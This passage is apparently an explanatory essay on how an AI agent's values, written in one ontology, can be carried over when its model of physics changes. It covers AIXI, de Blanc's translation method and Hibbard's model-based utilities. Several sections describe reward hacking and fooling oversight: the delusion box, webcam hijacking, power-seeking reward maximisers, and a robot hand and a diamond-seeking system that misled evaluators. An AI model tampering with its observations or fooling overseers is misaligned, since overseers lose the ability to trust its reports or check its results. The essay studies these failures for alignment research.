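# Interpreting one specification of values across worlds with different physical laws

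## What the question asks and why a decision-maker cannot avoid it

An agent that chooses its actions by their outcomes needs a standard for ranking outcomes, and someone has to write that standard in some vocabulary. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence have asked what happens to the standard if the world's physical laws differ from those the vocabulary assumes. A common example is an agent whose goal is to make diamonds. The Alignment Forum's entry *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus that contains six protons, however many neutrons it has.

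Suppose the agent lives in a world without carbon atoms as chemists conceive them. That world might have no protons but still have mines that yield something hard and clear, or it might contain nothing like a mineral. The agent might conclude that diamond cannot exist there, so nothing it does matters. It might go on producing the hard, clear stuff. Or its calculation might fail because the formula counts objects that do not exist in that world. The definition of diamond does not settle which of these should happen, and neither would a more careful definition in the same terms. The question is whether a single standard, fixed in advance, can rank outcomes sensibly in every world the agent might inhabit, and whether an agent that does not know its own physics could use it.

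### The basic terms

A value specification is an object, such as a formula, a program or a text, that is meant to determine how good each outcome is for an agent. The definition of diamond above can serve as one, as can a page of English describing what a household robot should care about. A utility function is a value specification that assigns each outcome a number, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. In the *Diamond maximizer* entry, an outcome is a whole history of the universe, and its number is the total time that carbon atoms spend with their four bonds in place.

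Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give the example of a choice between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so an agent that values only money, and values each dollar equally, takes it.

The domain of a utility function is the set of things it can be applied to. The diamond function applies to histories of worlds that contain nuclei and electrons, whereas a function that scored camera images would apply to sense data.

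An ontology is the set of objects, states and properties that an agent's model uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the old rule may have nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is no longer well defined because it was specified in an ontology the agent no longer uses. Ontology identification is the problem of making an agent pursue the same external things however its model represents them, for instance the same diamonds whether the model describes gemstones, atoms or quantum fields.

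The substrate of a valued thing is what it consists of at the lowest level of its world's physics. The substrate of a diamond in a ring is quantum fields, as far as anyone now knows. A bridge rule links the states of a physical theory to what the agent observes. For example, it might link light of a certain wavelength hitting a sensor to the pixel value "red".

### Why finite evidence forces the question

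*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* argues against trying to find the right physics first and writing the values afterwards. An agent has only finite information about its universe, so it has to allow for a very large variety of possible realities. If it decides by calculating utilities, it must be able to evaluate its utility function on each reality it can conceive.

The premise is hard to dispute, since any finite set of observations fits many theories. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the point to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data. If a watch shows 1 pm, it may be 1 pm, or it may be 3 pm and the watch is two hours slow. The simpler hypothesis deserves far more credence, but the other deserves some. Designers cannot remove the uncertainty by making a machine certain of one theory. Bensinger (2013) observes in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*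 that designers are not infinitely confident in quantum field theory themselves, and that making a machine more stubborn does not give it knowledge they lack.

A little arithmetic shows where this bites. Suppose an agent gives 70% probability to theory A, under which carbon atoms exist, and 30% to theory B, under which they do not. It can build a mine, worth 100 units of diamond if A is true, or a laboratory, worth 60 if A is true. Let *m* and *l* be the values of the mine and the laboratory if B is true. The expected utilities are

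mine: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3*m* = 70 + 0.3*m*

laboratory: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3*l* = 42 + 0.3*l*

The laboratory is the better choice exactly when *l* exceeds *m* by more than about 93. Without some value for that difference, the agent cannot rank the two plans, even though it thinks theory A is more likely.

Setting both unknowns to zero is itself a drastic answer to the question. The agent then chooses as if it were certain of A, and it is indifferent to everything that happens if B is true. Waiting for better evidence does not help much either. Experiments use up time and material, and whether they are worthwhile depends on what the agent could achieve under each theory, so the agent still needs *m* and *l* to decide whether to run them.

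People do seem to keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. Physicists have replaced solid atoms with nuclei and electrons, and these with quantum fields, yet people still want diamonds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest why: everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so values can survive a radical change in the low-level picture. This is a reason for some optimism, but only about low-level changes. Demski and Garrabrant would also like to be able to say what happens to values if the high level itself shifts radically, but they leave that question open.

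### Three kinds of other world

The question gets harder the further the other world departs from the expected one. In the mildest case, things look and behave the same at the everyday scale, and only the underlying physics differs. Diamonds still scratch glass, burn in oxygen and come out of the same mines, but the world is ultimately made of something nobody had in mind. For a chemist in 1900, the actual world is such a case. Most people would say without hesitation that its diamonds are diamonds, but an agent whose utility function counts indivisible atoms may not agree, and can go badly wrong even in this case.

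Other worlds have different laws but still contain a recognizable counterpart of the valued thing. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places, where it can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The natural reading of the goal is that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, with some stretching, the goal could also mean stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. So the old goal does not quite determine the new one, even in a toy world with an obvious counterpart.

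In the hardest case, the new world has no obvious counterpart to what the agent values. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, which all change at every tick according to how many of their neighbours are on. It has no mass, chemistry or light, and nothing in its rules corresponds to carbon, so it is unclear what an agent with the diamond goal should want there. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers the reverse case, an agent from the Game of Life that values gliders, which are small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. It is also unclear what this agent should want in a universe of quantum fields, which has no cells.

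The boundaries between these cases are blurry. A large enough pattern in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, including a simulation of a world with carbon chemistry. That world would look familiar from the inside, despite its odd substrate, but someone looking at the grid would see only cells turning on and off, and no diamonds. A value specification has to determine which description counts.

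### Not knowing the laws and not knowing one's place

An agent can be ignorant of the laws of its world or of its own location in it. Bensinger distinguishes these two kinds of ignorance with an imaginary agent called Cai, which believes its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or gray, and changes according to the tiles beside it. Cai has beliefs about the rule of change and a separate belief that it is the black tile in the centre. Its actual input is a series of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow) in groups of four, one colour for each neighbouring tile.

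Cai cannot get expectations about colours from beliefs about tiles without a bridge rule, for example that black tiles appear as cyan, white ones as yellow and gray ones as magenta. Bensinger describes two hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen. One combines this simple bridge rule with complicated laws that have many exceptions. The other has a single law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge rule needs an exception for a gray tile to the north, which looks black. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the hidden tiles and about future colours. Because an agent can simplify the physics by complicating the bridge rule, or the reverse, it needs some policy on how much complexity to tolerate in each.

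For realistic physics, the bridge from a theory to observations is more complex than the theory itself. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that a theory of quantum fields may be short and elegant, while the translation from fields to what a camera will show is enormously complicated.

The two kinds of ignorance affect an agent's values differently. If the agent in the corridor knows that there are four places but not which one it occupies, its goal is well defined and it lacks only probabilities. If it does not know whether there are four places or five, the goal may have no settled meaning in one of the cases. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about the state within a model from uncertainty about the model itself, but also considers dropping the distinction. One could put everything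 into a single large model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalize to the rest. This would simplify the formalism, but the agent would still need a rule for generalizing. Ignorance of place does matter to values in one respect, because a goal that contains "here" or "my", such as keeping this room warm, has no definite object until the agent has located itself, whereas a count of all the diamond in a universe is the same from everywhere.

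### AIXI, an agent that assumes no particular physics

Much of the literature starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs all computable explanations of its observations and maximizes reward. Understanding how it weighs them requires a measure of simplicity.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it: K(x) = min{length(p) : U(p) = x}, where U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. The first is all 9s, and a one-line loop can print it. The second is random, so its shortest program must contain essentially all the digits. The first is therefore much simpler, though both are equally long. Complexity depends somewhat on the choice of U. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every object,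 but for any given object someone could design a machine on which its program is very short. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore ask for a "natural" machine, and concede that no rigorous definition of one exists.

The Solomonoff measure weights sequences by simplicity. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as the distribution of outputs from a universal machine whose input is a series of coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries, and a 20-bit program about once in a million, so each extra bit halves a program's contribution. Sequences with short programs therefore get more weight, in line with Occam's razor, while every computable sequence gets some, in line with Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

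AIXI applies such a weighting to environments. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it received, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the mixture. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this weighting. They also list its defects: no computer can run it, and it cannot model itself as part of the world because it is not among the environments it considers.

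AIXI never has an ontological crisis because its values are defined over the reward signal, which means the same thing in every hypothesis, whatever the physics. That would settle the question if it asked only whether some value specification applies in all computable worlds. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders of agents care about changes in the environment. A reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the system that issues it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because a pure reward maximizer would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. These functions still apply to histories of actions and percepts, so they can favour histories full of pictures of diamonds, but the diamonds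 themselves are outside their domain.

AIXI's weighting also has an odd consequence for physics, which Kosoy illustrates with a towel thrown over a camera, turning every pixel black. An agent of AIXI's type can consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. This would be a very contrived law of physics, but it takes few extra bits to specify because "all pixels black" is easy to describe in terms of the camera's output. Short programs for an agent's observations therefore need not correspond to simple physical laws, and an agent that weighs worlds this way may take seriously worlds that no physicist would.

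### The rival answers

The main proposals differ in what they assign value to. De Blanc defines a utility function for one ontology and translates it into others through a map between the models. In another approach, the agent searches its current model for the valued thing, identifying it by its structure, by its role as the cause of certain observations, or as a category the model already contains. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* defines utility on all infinite binary sequences, which stand in for the Level IV multiverse (Max Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures). It combines this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that is best across all the worlds it cares about, without first using evidence to rule any out. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, provide a framework in which value can depend on which computations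 a universe runs, regardless of how its physics describes the states that run them. The last proposal assigns values to statements, such as "there is a diamond on the table", and extends those values to new statements as the agent learns to make them.

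## Values written for one physics and translated to another

One way to avoid translating values at all is to define them over what the agent perceives, as AIXI does with its rewards.

### Values over sense data

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the standard formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a noisy, incomplete observation of the world's state and chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. New physics replaces the set of states and the rules for moving between them. The possible observations and actions are set by the agent's hardware and stay the same, so a function that scores sequences of observations still applies.

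Even so, such a function does not cover every case. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that predict percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter ask what utility a history should have when it breaks off. The percepts do not determine the answer, which can change which policy is best. In their example, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each use carries a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. If the end of the history is the agent's death and nothing afterwards counts, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance, with the agent assuming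 the worst. The worst available reward here is 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) lists objective histories among AIXI's classical assumptions. If a world's physics allowed no single fact about what an agent had observed, even a utility function over percepts might be ill-defined.

These defects are small compared with what happens when the agent can influence its own camera. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, let 1 be the highest possible reward, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since the agent can set its reward to 1 permanently. Leaving it alone is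 worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds for *r* = 0.5 and about 91% for *r* = 0.9. An agent that expects more reward without the box has to be more certain that the box exists, but it will always use the box if it is certain enough.

An agent with a goal instead of a reward also uses the box if the goal is a function of its observations. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the kind that seeks observations it cannot predict avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from a display it has programmed itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) remarks that these arguments are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau write them formally.

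An agent that values pictures of diamonds can build a machine that seizes its webcam and shows it such pictures, as Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out. (Arbital was a website for explaining AI safety. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits the page to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.) A milder version of this failure has occurred in practice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human evaluators judged from a video that did not settle whether the hand held anything, so they sometimes approved when it was merely in front of the ball.

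### An agent that believes only in atoms

If the goal is diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds, the utility function has to apply to diamonds themselves. But AIXI has no identifiable representation of diamonds to apply it to, because its hypotheses are programs and designers know only the format of the programs' predictions, not how they represent the world. Even if one program modeled every atom on Earth, designers would not know which parts of it represented diamonds.

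Arbital's page therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses all share a format that the designers understand. The designers in the story know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build the agent as follows.

1. It considers only worlds made of classical atoms. Each atom is a record with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with.
2. Its utility function counts the records of type 6 that list exactly four other records of type 6. Because every hypothesis has the same format, the count works on any future the agent can imagine.
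3. A fixed bridge rule tells it how simulated light falling on its webcam turns into webcam data. The agent runs on an immensely powerful computer that nothing in the world can damage, so it need not worry about its own survival.
4. It starts with probabilities for the various atomic worlds, revises them by Bayes's rule as data come in, and takes the action with the most expected diamond over some finite period.

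Classical physics makes some wrong predictions, such as that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths. So in the thought experiment, the designers may also patch their rules until these reproduce everything anyone has observed so far.

Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. No hypothesis it can hold describes a world of nuclei and quantum fields. It could add an exception to the atomic laws for each surprising result, but the list would keep growing, and the agent gives long hypotheses little weight. The simplest explanation left to it is that the world is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, also built of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

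The agent now tries to maximize diamond in the world outside the giant computer. Diamonds in mines do not count, because on this hypothesis they are only data inside the simulation and contain no fundamental carbon atoms. Digging matters only if it changes something in the outer world. Pärnpuu describes the agent as treating subatomic particles as an illusion fed to it through its inputs. It is unclear what the agent would do, and Arbital does not offer a prediction.

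The agent in the story weighs its hypotheses correctly and counts what its designers told it to count. A sensible diamond-maker would have decided that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would have kept making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of writing a rule for this reinterpretation "utility rebinding".

Replacing the atomic format with one for quantum fields would remove this failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and they may not be fundamental. To ask its programmers what to do, the agent would first have to find them, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it faces the same difficulty. According to Arbital, real systems are also likely to encounter the problem well before they discover new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its beliefs about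 physics.

### No belief and no concern

According to Arbital's page, AIXI-atomic would still fail in the same way if it could believe in quantum worlds and nothing else about it changed. Giving those worlds constant utility produces the same behaviour as giving them no probability.

The reason is short enough to write out. Let *q* be the probability of all the quantum worlds together, and let *V*(*a*) be the diamond that action *a* yields on average if the world is made of classical atoms. An agent that cannot believe in quantum worlds ranks its actions by *V*(*a*). A second agent does believe in them, but its utility function returns the same number *c* for everything that happens there. It ranks its actions by

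(1 − *q*)*V*(*a*) + *qc*

The term *qc* is the same for every action, and 1 − *q* is positive as long as *q* is below 1, so both agents rank all actions in the same order. Suppose *q* is 0.999999 and two plans yield 50 and 20 units of diamond in the atomic worlds. With *c* = 0, the second agent assigns them values of 0.00005 and 0.00002. It prefers the first despite the tiny difference, because nothing else distinguishes the plans. Setting *c* to 1,000 or −1,000 shifts both values by the same amount.

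New evidence does not make the agents differ either. Observations may raise or lower *q*, but Bayes's rule gives both agents the same relative weights among the atomic worlds. The argument requires that the agent's actions cannot change which kind of world it is in, which seems safe to assume for the laws of physics.

An agent could therefore be nearly certain of quantum theory and still base its decisions on the one-in-a-million chance that a giant atomic computer is deceiving it. Setting both unknown values to zero in the earlier choice between a mine and a laboratory had the same effect on a smaller scale. More generally, probability and utility can be traded against each other, and constant utility is the extreme case. A repair has to assign some outcomes in the new worlds higher utility than others.

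### Tegmark's statement of the difficulty

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) doubts that suitable values exist to be translated. An intelligent machine has reason both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goals. Tegmark argues that these aims can conflict, because a better model may show that a goal is undefined. His example is a machine built to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls.

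This case is harder than the diamond case because diamonds still exist in quantum theory, though with an unexpected composition, while nothing in the new theory corresponds to a soul. Tegmark suspects that goals such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life might have the same problem as souls.

One might try to state the goal in terms of fundamental physics from the start. Quantum effects aside, Tegmark says, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. It is unclear whether time has an end, and an arrangement reached earlier would typically not last. A function that scored every arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). Most of these contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience is little guide to how good they are.

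Some quantities seem definable for every arrangement. Tegmark's list includes the share of matter in the form of some organism, the computing capacity of the universe and its amount of consciousness, if a proposed mathematical measure of consciousness is right. None is an attractive goal. Maximizing consciousness could favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. Maximizing entropy, which physics also defines, leads towards a uniform universe where nothing changes. Tegmark concludes that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable, and that a machine with a rigorously defined goal could probably pursue it better without humans.

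The argument against these particular goals is persuasive, but the claim that goals in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined is less so. Stating a goal in physical quantities makes it precise within a theory, but the goal is safe only as long as the next theory keeps the same quantities. AIXI-atomic's goal is a count over arrangements of what its designers took to be the basic particles, and it fails when those particles turn out to have parts. Energy and entropy have survived several revolutions in physics, but a physicist of 1900 might have said the same of atoms.

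### De Blanc's translation method

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a formula for utility rebinding in very small models, although Arbital's page later stated that nobody had even a candidate. The programmers write a utility function for an ontology they understand, and a procedure translates it into other ontologies. Ideally this happens before anyone turns the agent on, so that it starts with a utility function for every model it may come to believe.

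De Blanc's models are finite versions of the process described above. A model has *n* hidden states, and the agent has fixed sets of motor symbols (its possible actions) and sensor symbols (its possible observations). For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*<sup>*x*</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. In all of these matrices, each column corresponds to a current state, and its entries add up to 1.

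Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The method looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀. The map runs backwards because the agent needs to look up an old value for each new state. It is also probabilistic: it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U*∘φ, which means applying φ first and then *U*:

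new utility of state *j* = sum over old states *i* of φ(*i*, *j*) × *U*(*i*)

If a new state corresponds with 70% probability to an old state worth 10 and otherwise to one worth 0, it is worth 7.

Almost any φ would yield some utility function, so de Blanc needs a standard for choosing a good φ. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly one to one. To measure how closely φ meets this standard, de Blanc introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.

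The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other through them. To predict an action's result in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will see. In symbols:

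- φ⁻¹*T*₀<sup>*x*</sup>φ should be close to *T*₁<sup>*x*</sup>, and φ*T*₁<sup>*x*</sup>φ⁻¹ close to *T*₀<sup>*x*</sup>, for every action *x*
- *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows the verbal description.)

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *P* and an approximation *Q*, it is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all possibilities. It is zero if the two agree, and infinite if *Q* gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under *P*. The order of the distributions matters. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads 90%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits, but swapping the two distributions makes it about 0.53 bits. De Blanc treats each model's own matrix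 as the truth and the translated one as the approximation, then adds up the divergences of all the columns in all the comparisons and chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

### The corridor worked out

De Blanc tries the method on the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The first four rows of the table give the old model's transition matrix for a step to the right, and the last three give its sensor matrix.

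| Old model | from place 1 | from place 2 | from place 3 | from place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrives at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arrives at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arrives at 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| arrives at 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sees left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sees neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sees right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent moves one place to the right, or stays put if already at the right end. The matrix for a step to the left is the mirror image. The new model has the same pattern but adds a third place in the middle, from which neither end is visible.

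A simple hill-climbing program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the cost. It ended in different places on different runs. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| φ | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map φ matches the new ends to the old ends and their neighbours to the old neighbours, and it splits the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The old utility function gave 1 to place 4 and 0 to the rest. Composed with φ, it gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent goes to the right end, as one would hope.

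The map in the other direction is less tidy:

| φ⁻¹ | old 1 | old 2 | old 3 | old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| new 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| new 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| new 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| new 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information at the ends of the corridor, but it recovers less in the middle than De Blanc says. For example, translating new place 3 into the old model and back puts only 0.276 of the probability on place 3 and most of the rest on its two neighbours.

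The success is also easier to achieve than it looks. At new place 5 the agent always sees the right end, and in the old model it sees the right end only at place 4. Matching place 5 to any other place would make the translated model predict the wrong observation and incur a penalty. The sensor terms alone therefore favour the right answer over the reading in which the agent stops one step short. But a goal that sensors can identify in this way needs no translation, because the designers could have told the agent to reach a position where it sees the right end.

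The transition terms matter more when the goal is in the middle of the corridor. If the agent valued old place 3, composing that goal with φ gives new place 4 a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of 0.496. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" described the same place in the old corridor but describe different places in the new one. The method gives full value to the place second from the right and about half to the place third from the left. This is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the original goal requires it.

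### A swap that costs nothing

The method is most needed when the sensors do not reveal what the agent values, and in that case it can fail completely. Suppose a sealed vault contains either a diamond or a glass copy. The agent's model has a hidden state for each, and the agent assigns 1 to the diamond state and 0 to the glass state. No action changes what is in the vault, and both states produce the same camera image. The agent then adopts a new model with the same structure, which also has a diamond state and a glass state.

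Matching diamond with diamond and glass with glass lets each model simulate the other perfectly, and so does matching diamond with glass and glass with diamond. Every transition matrix here leaves the state unchanged, so swapping the states before and after a transition has no effect. Swapping the two columns of the sensor matrix has no effect either, because they are identical. These are the only two maps that give a perfect simulation, and the second makes the agent value glass. A hill-climbing program could end at either, depending on where it starts.

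More computing power would not help, because the failure follows from de Blanc's first requirement, that labels should not matter. Nothing in the models' structure marks one of the two states as the diamond. Lang and Forré describe an experiment with a similar problem. An overseer program could not detect whether an AI system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost.

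In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result that helps to explain which hidden quantities can safely be carried from one physics to another. It concerns two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, but each explains the connection between the sets with its own hidden variables. The first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses, if and only if each set of observations is enough on its own to determine the first agent's variable. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition. It can be determined from any sizable portion of the gas, and once it is known, one portion gives no further information about another. De Blanc's agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature therefore has a goal with a good chance of surviving the move from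 classical to quantum physics, even though the atoms in its definition do not. The contents of the vault affect no observation, so another agent could predict everything just as well without representing them.

### Limits and objections

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. φ needs a column for every state of the new model, and a world of 300 cells that are each on or off has 2<sup>300</sup> states, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Translating from atoms to quantum fields would involve far more states. De Blanc also leaves open how to treat continuous models and models whose time steps differ in length.

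The assumption of fixed sensors and motors may cause the most trouble for an agent that does science. The method compares models by what they predict for the same actions and observations. Physicists often discover new laws with new instruments. An agent that connects itself to a particle detector changes its set of observations just when it is likely to need a translation.

In a forum discussion of de Blanc's paper, one commenter thought that changes of ontology raise so many hard philosophical problems that it was premature to look for specific algorithms. De Blanc would probably mostly agree, since the paper's stated aim was to open the subject and not to close it. Another commenter asked why the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and whether an agent would behave erratically as it changed ontologies. There is a fairly good answer to the worry about asymmetry.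 Each model serves once as the truth and once as the approximation, so swapping the two models, along with the two maps, leaves the total divergence unchanged.

The worry about erratic behaviour is more justified. Suppose the agent values old place 3, adopts the five-place model and later returns to the four-place one. If it translates its current goal each time, it will give place 3 a utility of 0.856 and place 2 a utility of 0.134. Some of its concern has shifted to the neighbouring place, and more would shift with every round trip. The agent can avoid this by keeping its original utility function and always translating from that, as it would under de Blanc's plan of preparing all the translations in advance.

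Another objection is that the translated values may be too coarse. Imagine an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, that prefers higher numbers. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If φ sends positions 30 to 39 to old position 3, the agent is indifferent among all ten, and its utility jumps at 40, though it presumably wanted utility to rise smoothly. But φ can divide position 35 between old positions 3 and 4, much as it divides the middle of the corridor, so that average utility can rise gradually. Whether the selected map has this form depends on how the agent moves along the line. Designers could also add an explicit preference for smooth or simple utility functions, but this would add a value judgement that the original goal did not contain.

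Perhaps the agent should also not have to search for φ. When scientists replace a theory, they usually learn how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Relativity, for example, gives nearly the same results as Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Pärnpuu argues that translation is fairly straightforward wherever a law connects a category in one theory with a category in the other, and cites the molecular theory of heat. (Philosophers call these "bridge laws", which differ from bridge rules.) Such a law could settle the vault example if it specified what diamond and glass are in the new theory. Its reach is limited, though. Newton's mechanics is inaccurate for objects near the speed of light, so a correspondence drawn from slow objects may not give values for fast ones.

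Both de Blanc's map and a full set of such laws would translate every state of one world into another. An agent that wants diamonds could leave everything else untranslated if it could find the diamonds in its new model.

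## Finding the valued thing by its description, its causes or a natural category

Designers could give the agent a search procedure instead of a translation. The procedure looks for diamonds in the agent's current model and passes the amount it finds to the utility function. When the agent adopts a new theory, it runs the same procedure on the new model. They don't have to know in advance that diamond will be, say, category 803,844 on an internal list, as long as the procedure can find it.

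To help a search find diamond in the agent's model, the designers could describe diamond's structure or tell the agent to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. They could also rely on any good model already having a category for diamond. All three approaches assume that the model has parts a procedure can read.

### What there is to search

AIXI's hypotheses do not meet that assumption, because designers can read only their predictions. One program might simulate a large universe until an intelligent civilization evolves in it, then induce that civilization to predict the camera's images. To find diamonds in this program, a procedure would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization and work out what its members think. Even then, it would succeed only if the civilization had already estimated how much diamond there is around AIXI.

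Requiring hypotheses to be dynamic Bayesian networks would let a procedure trace the causes of a pixel, which it cannot do in an arbitrary program. Such a network is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its probabilities from the variables that influence it, which makes the causal links explicit. The restriction rules out very little, since these networks can represent any computation with bounded memory.

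The same flexibility limits the benefit. If the simplest network that fits the evidence works by simulating another program, which in turn simulates the world, the diamonds are again inside something unreadable. The hope is to find a richer language of objects, causes and categories in which the simplest successful hypothesis is also readable.

### Matching a description

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an agent that infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's internal states. Since the designers do not know what the model will look like, they write specifications, such as texts, images, tables or mathematical descriptions, for the agent to match to structures in it. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

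Hibbard describes a world with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise, but this result is reversed with 1% probability. The agent observes *s* and *v* but not *r*. At each step it sets a variable of its own, and it scores 1 if that variable equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. It can also overwrite its observations, so it has the equivalent of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

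The designers do not tell the agent about *r*. During training, the agent notices that its observations usually repeat a sequence of seven patterns. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to track a sequence of seven, so the shortest network that fits the evidence contains a third, unseen switch. The specification matches that switch, and the agent starts to maximize its score.

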